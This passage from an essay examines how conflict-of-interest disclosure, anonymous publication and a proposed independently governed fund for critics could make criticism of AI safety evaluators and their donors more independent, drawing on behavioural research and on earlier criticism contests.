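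Disclosure works much better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, and they advised partners who could see only nine of the dots. When every adviser earned more if the partner guessed too high, disclosure made the advice worse. It was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 without it. Other advisers could choose between that arrangement and being paid for accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict of interest, but when they had to disclose their choice, 33% did. Disclosure also reduced the average overestimate in their advice from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of partners who guessed correctly from 14% to 35%.

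AI evaluators should therefore have to disclose shares, consulting work and job talks in detail, because they can avoid all of these. METR, for example, refuses donations from AI companies' employees, so it has none to disclose. Evaluators would find it harder to give up a ten-year friendship or a need for access to unreleased models, and disclosing these could make them feel free to be less careful. But the advisers in these experiments were anonymous and had no professional reputation at stake. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers thought their role was to put clients first, and increase it when they thought self-interest was normal. METR's staff seem more likely to resemble the first kind of adviser.

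Readers also struggle to use disclosed information. Maderer (2019), in the Carnegie Mellon University article *Study*, describes an experiment in which telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest made no difference to their recommendations. People may even feel pressure to accept advice after a disclosure. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that some worried that rejecting the advice would look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. That worry could be strong in AI safety, where the reader of an evaluator's report may be a friend of its author.

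Laws that made drug companies' payments to doctors public had mixed results, according to the studies reviewed in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. After Massachusetts made disclosure compulsory, doctors there prescribed several kinds of drug less often, including cheap generics that no company was paying them to promote. The federal law hardly changed average payments, and companies began paying more to fewer doctors. Disclosure is still worth having because outsiders such as Bak-Coleman need it to map evaluators' ties. But it can't replace a rule that bars panellists with relevant ties from voting, like the one the American heart associations use.

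### Publishing without a name

Anonymous publication protects critics from donors, employers and friends, and it costs almost nothing. The 2022 contest showed that it can work, since two of the seven runner-up prizes went to detailed anonymous evaluations of Animal Charity Evaluators and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both evaluations relied largely on facts that readers could check, so the authors' names mattered less.

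Anonymity also hides the critic's own conflicts of interest. Readers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* could ask about Hendrycks's work for xAI only because he had signed it. Readers also cannot tell whether ten anonymous critiques come from ten people or from one.

A trusted intermediary could help readers judge anonymous criticism. A university or journal, for example, could learn the author's identity in confidence, then confirm that she had worked on AI evaluations for five years, had no ties to a rival company and hadn't written the other critiques it had published. She would need to approve the description first, in case it identified her. The intermediary would have to be one that Anthropic and the main donors couldn't pressure to reveal her name.

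Anonymity doesn't help critics get hired or funded. *Doing EA Better* had ten anonymous authors, who can't list it on a job application without revealing who they are. Someone who spends half her time on excellent anonymous criticism will look half as productive as her colleagues when she applies for her next grant. To get credit for that work, she needs an employer who knows what she wrote and values it.

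### A fund for critics

Several people have proposed organisations that would pay for independent safety research or criticism. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies have incentives to prefer safety measures that help them make money, so a separate organisation should fund researchers at nonprofits and universities. That would make researchers independent of the companies, but the fund could still get all its money from Coefficient Giving. A forum user has proposed a permanent red-team organisation that would pay "finder's fees" for useful critiques. This would avoid the long wait between contests, but critics would still have to do the work before knowing whether anyone would pay.

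A fund that employed critics for several years could deal with both problems. As an illustration, suppose donors set aside 1% of $1 billion in annual grants. That would give the fund $10 million a year, slightly less than Coefficient Giving committed on an average day in August 2026. It could pay for 40 researchers at $250,000 each, including their salaries, taxes and computing. (If running the fund took 8% of its budget, it could afford about 37.) That is roughly as many people as METR employs. The fund might have these rules:

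| Subject | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Donors hand over $50 million, enough for five years, and can't take it back. They decide about the next five years at the end of the third. | A donor who dislikes a report can't stop work in progress, and the fund always has at least two years' notice. |
| Trustees | Seven people serve single terms of seven years, with one term ending each year. The first seven serve between one and seven years. | Someone who controlled every new appointment would need four years to get a majority. |
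| Choosing trustees | Scholars of auditing, medicine, engineering and other fields nominate candidates, and a lottery picks among them. Nobody may have had money from an AI company or one of the fund's donors in the past four years. | Donors can't choose their own judges or know in advance whom to befriend. |
| Removing trustees | Five of the other six must vote for it, and an outside arbitrator must find fraud, a hidden conflict of interest or long neglect of duty. | Trustees can't lose their seats for supporting an unpopular critic. |
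| Researchers | They get four-year terms and choose which strategies to test. The fund pays them the same whatever they conclude. | Ten posts open each year, and nobody has to find fault to keep a job. |
| Publication | The organisation under review gets two weeks to correct facts but has no veto. The fund's donors must answer within 90 days. | Silence becomes visible, and donors have to say which points they accept. |

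The last rule exists because good criticism often changes nothing. *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* describes many obstacles between having a valuable criticism and changing a decision, including that critics often misunderstand how the decision-makers think. GiveWell's response to criticism about deworming is a good model for donors, because GiveWell said which part of the criticism it accepted and estimated how much money was at stake.

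The fund would not give critics access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Critics can study many questions about strategy without it, but for the rest, the fund's researchers would have to rely on evaluators such as METR, or on a government that could require access.

The most obvious objection is that the same donors would still be paying. They would have less influence than now because they couldn't choose the critics or withdraw the money. But they could refuse to renew the funding for another five years, and trustees who wanted the fund to survive might become more cautious as the renewal decision approached. Spreading the cost would help. If all eleven funders in the bulletin gave 1% of their expected 2026 grants, the fund would get about $18 million a year, and losing any donor except Coefficient Giving would reduce that by a fifth or less. An endowment would be safer still, but at a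 4% annual payout it would take $250 million to produce $10 million a year, and donors who expect powerful AI within a few years won't want to lock up that much money.

Donors could also use the fund as an excuse. Mowshowitz worried that the 2022 contest would let people tell themselves they had dealt with deep criticism when they hadn't. Coefficient Giving might point to the fund's 40 critics whenever someone complained about its other grants, and ordinary safety groups might leave criticism to the specialists. The fund's trustees could reduce this risk by giving some of the posts to people who stayed at their existing institutions and spent half their time on criticism.

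A fund for critics may also attract people who enjoy disagreeing. Suppose its researchers examine 100 claims, of which 20 are seriously wrong. Careful researchers might catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly reject 8 of the 80 sound ones, so two thirds of their 24 criticisms would be right. Researchers who thought their careers depended on finding faults might catch 18 but wrongly reject 24. Only 43% of their 42 criticisms would be right, which would give companies a good excuse to ignore all of them. Paying researchers the same for favourable conclusions as for critical ones would help, but those who wanted to be famous would still prefer to find a scandal. The fund could follow the Gujarat example and have a separate team re-examine one report in five, chosen at random. Trustees could then consider researchers' accuracy rather than their fame when deciding whom to reappoint.

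Good critics may be too scarce to fill 40 posts. The judge who read 170 entries to the 2022 contest found dozens of new points but wrote that most people made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. Bates won prizes in both contests, which could mean that there are few strong critics. But Bates came from outside the movement and used methods from health economics that few people in it knew. A fund that recruited accountants, safety engineers and historians of the arms race might find critics whom a safety group would not have thought to hire. They would need perhaps a year to learn how AI companies work, and some would turn out to be unsuited to the job.

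Hiring the best existing safety researchers would also take them away from other research. The fund could start with ten researchers. At $2.5 million a year, the original $50 million would last 20 years. The trustees could stop there if the first ten produced work that changed nobody's plans. If these researchers found serious mistakes, other donors would have a reason to pay for the remaining 30.
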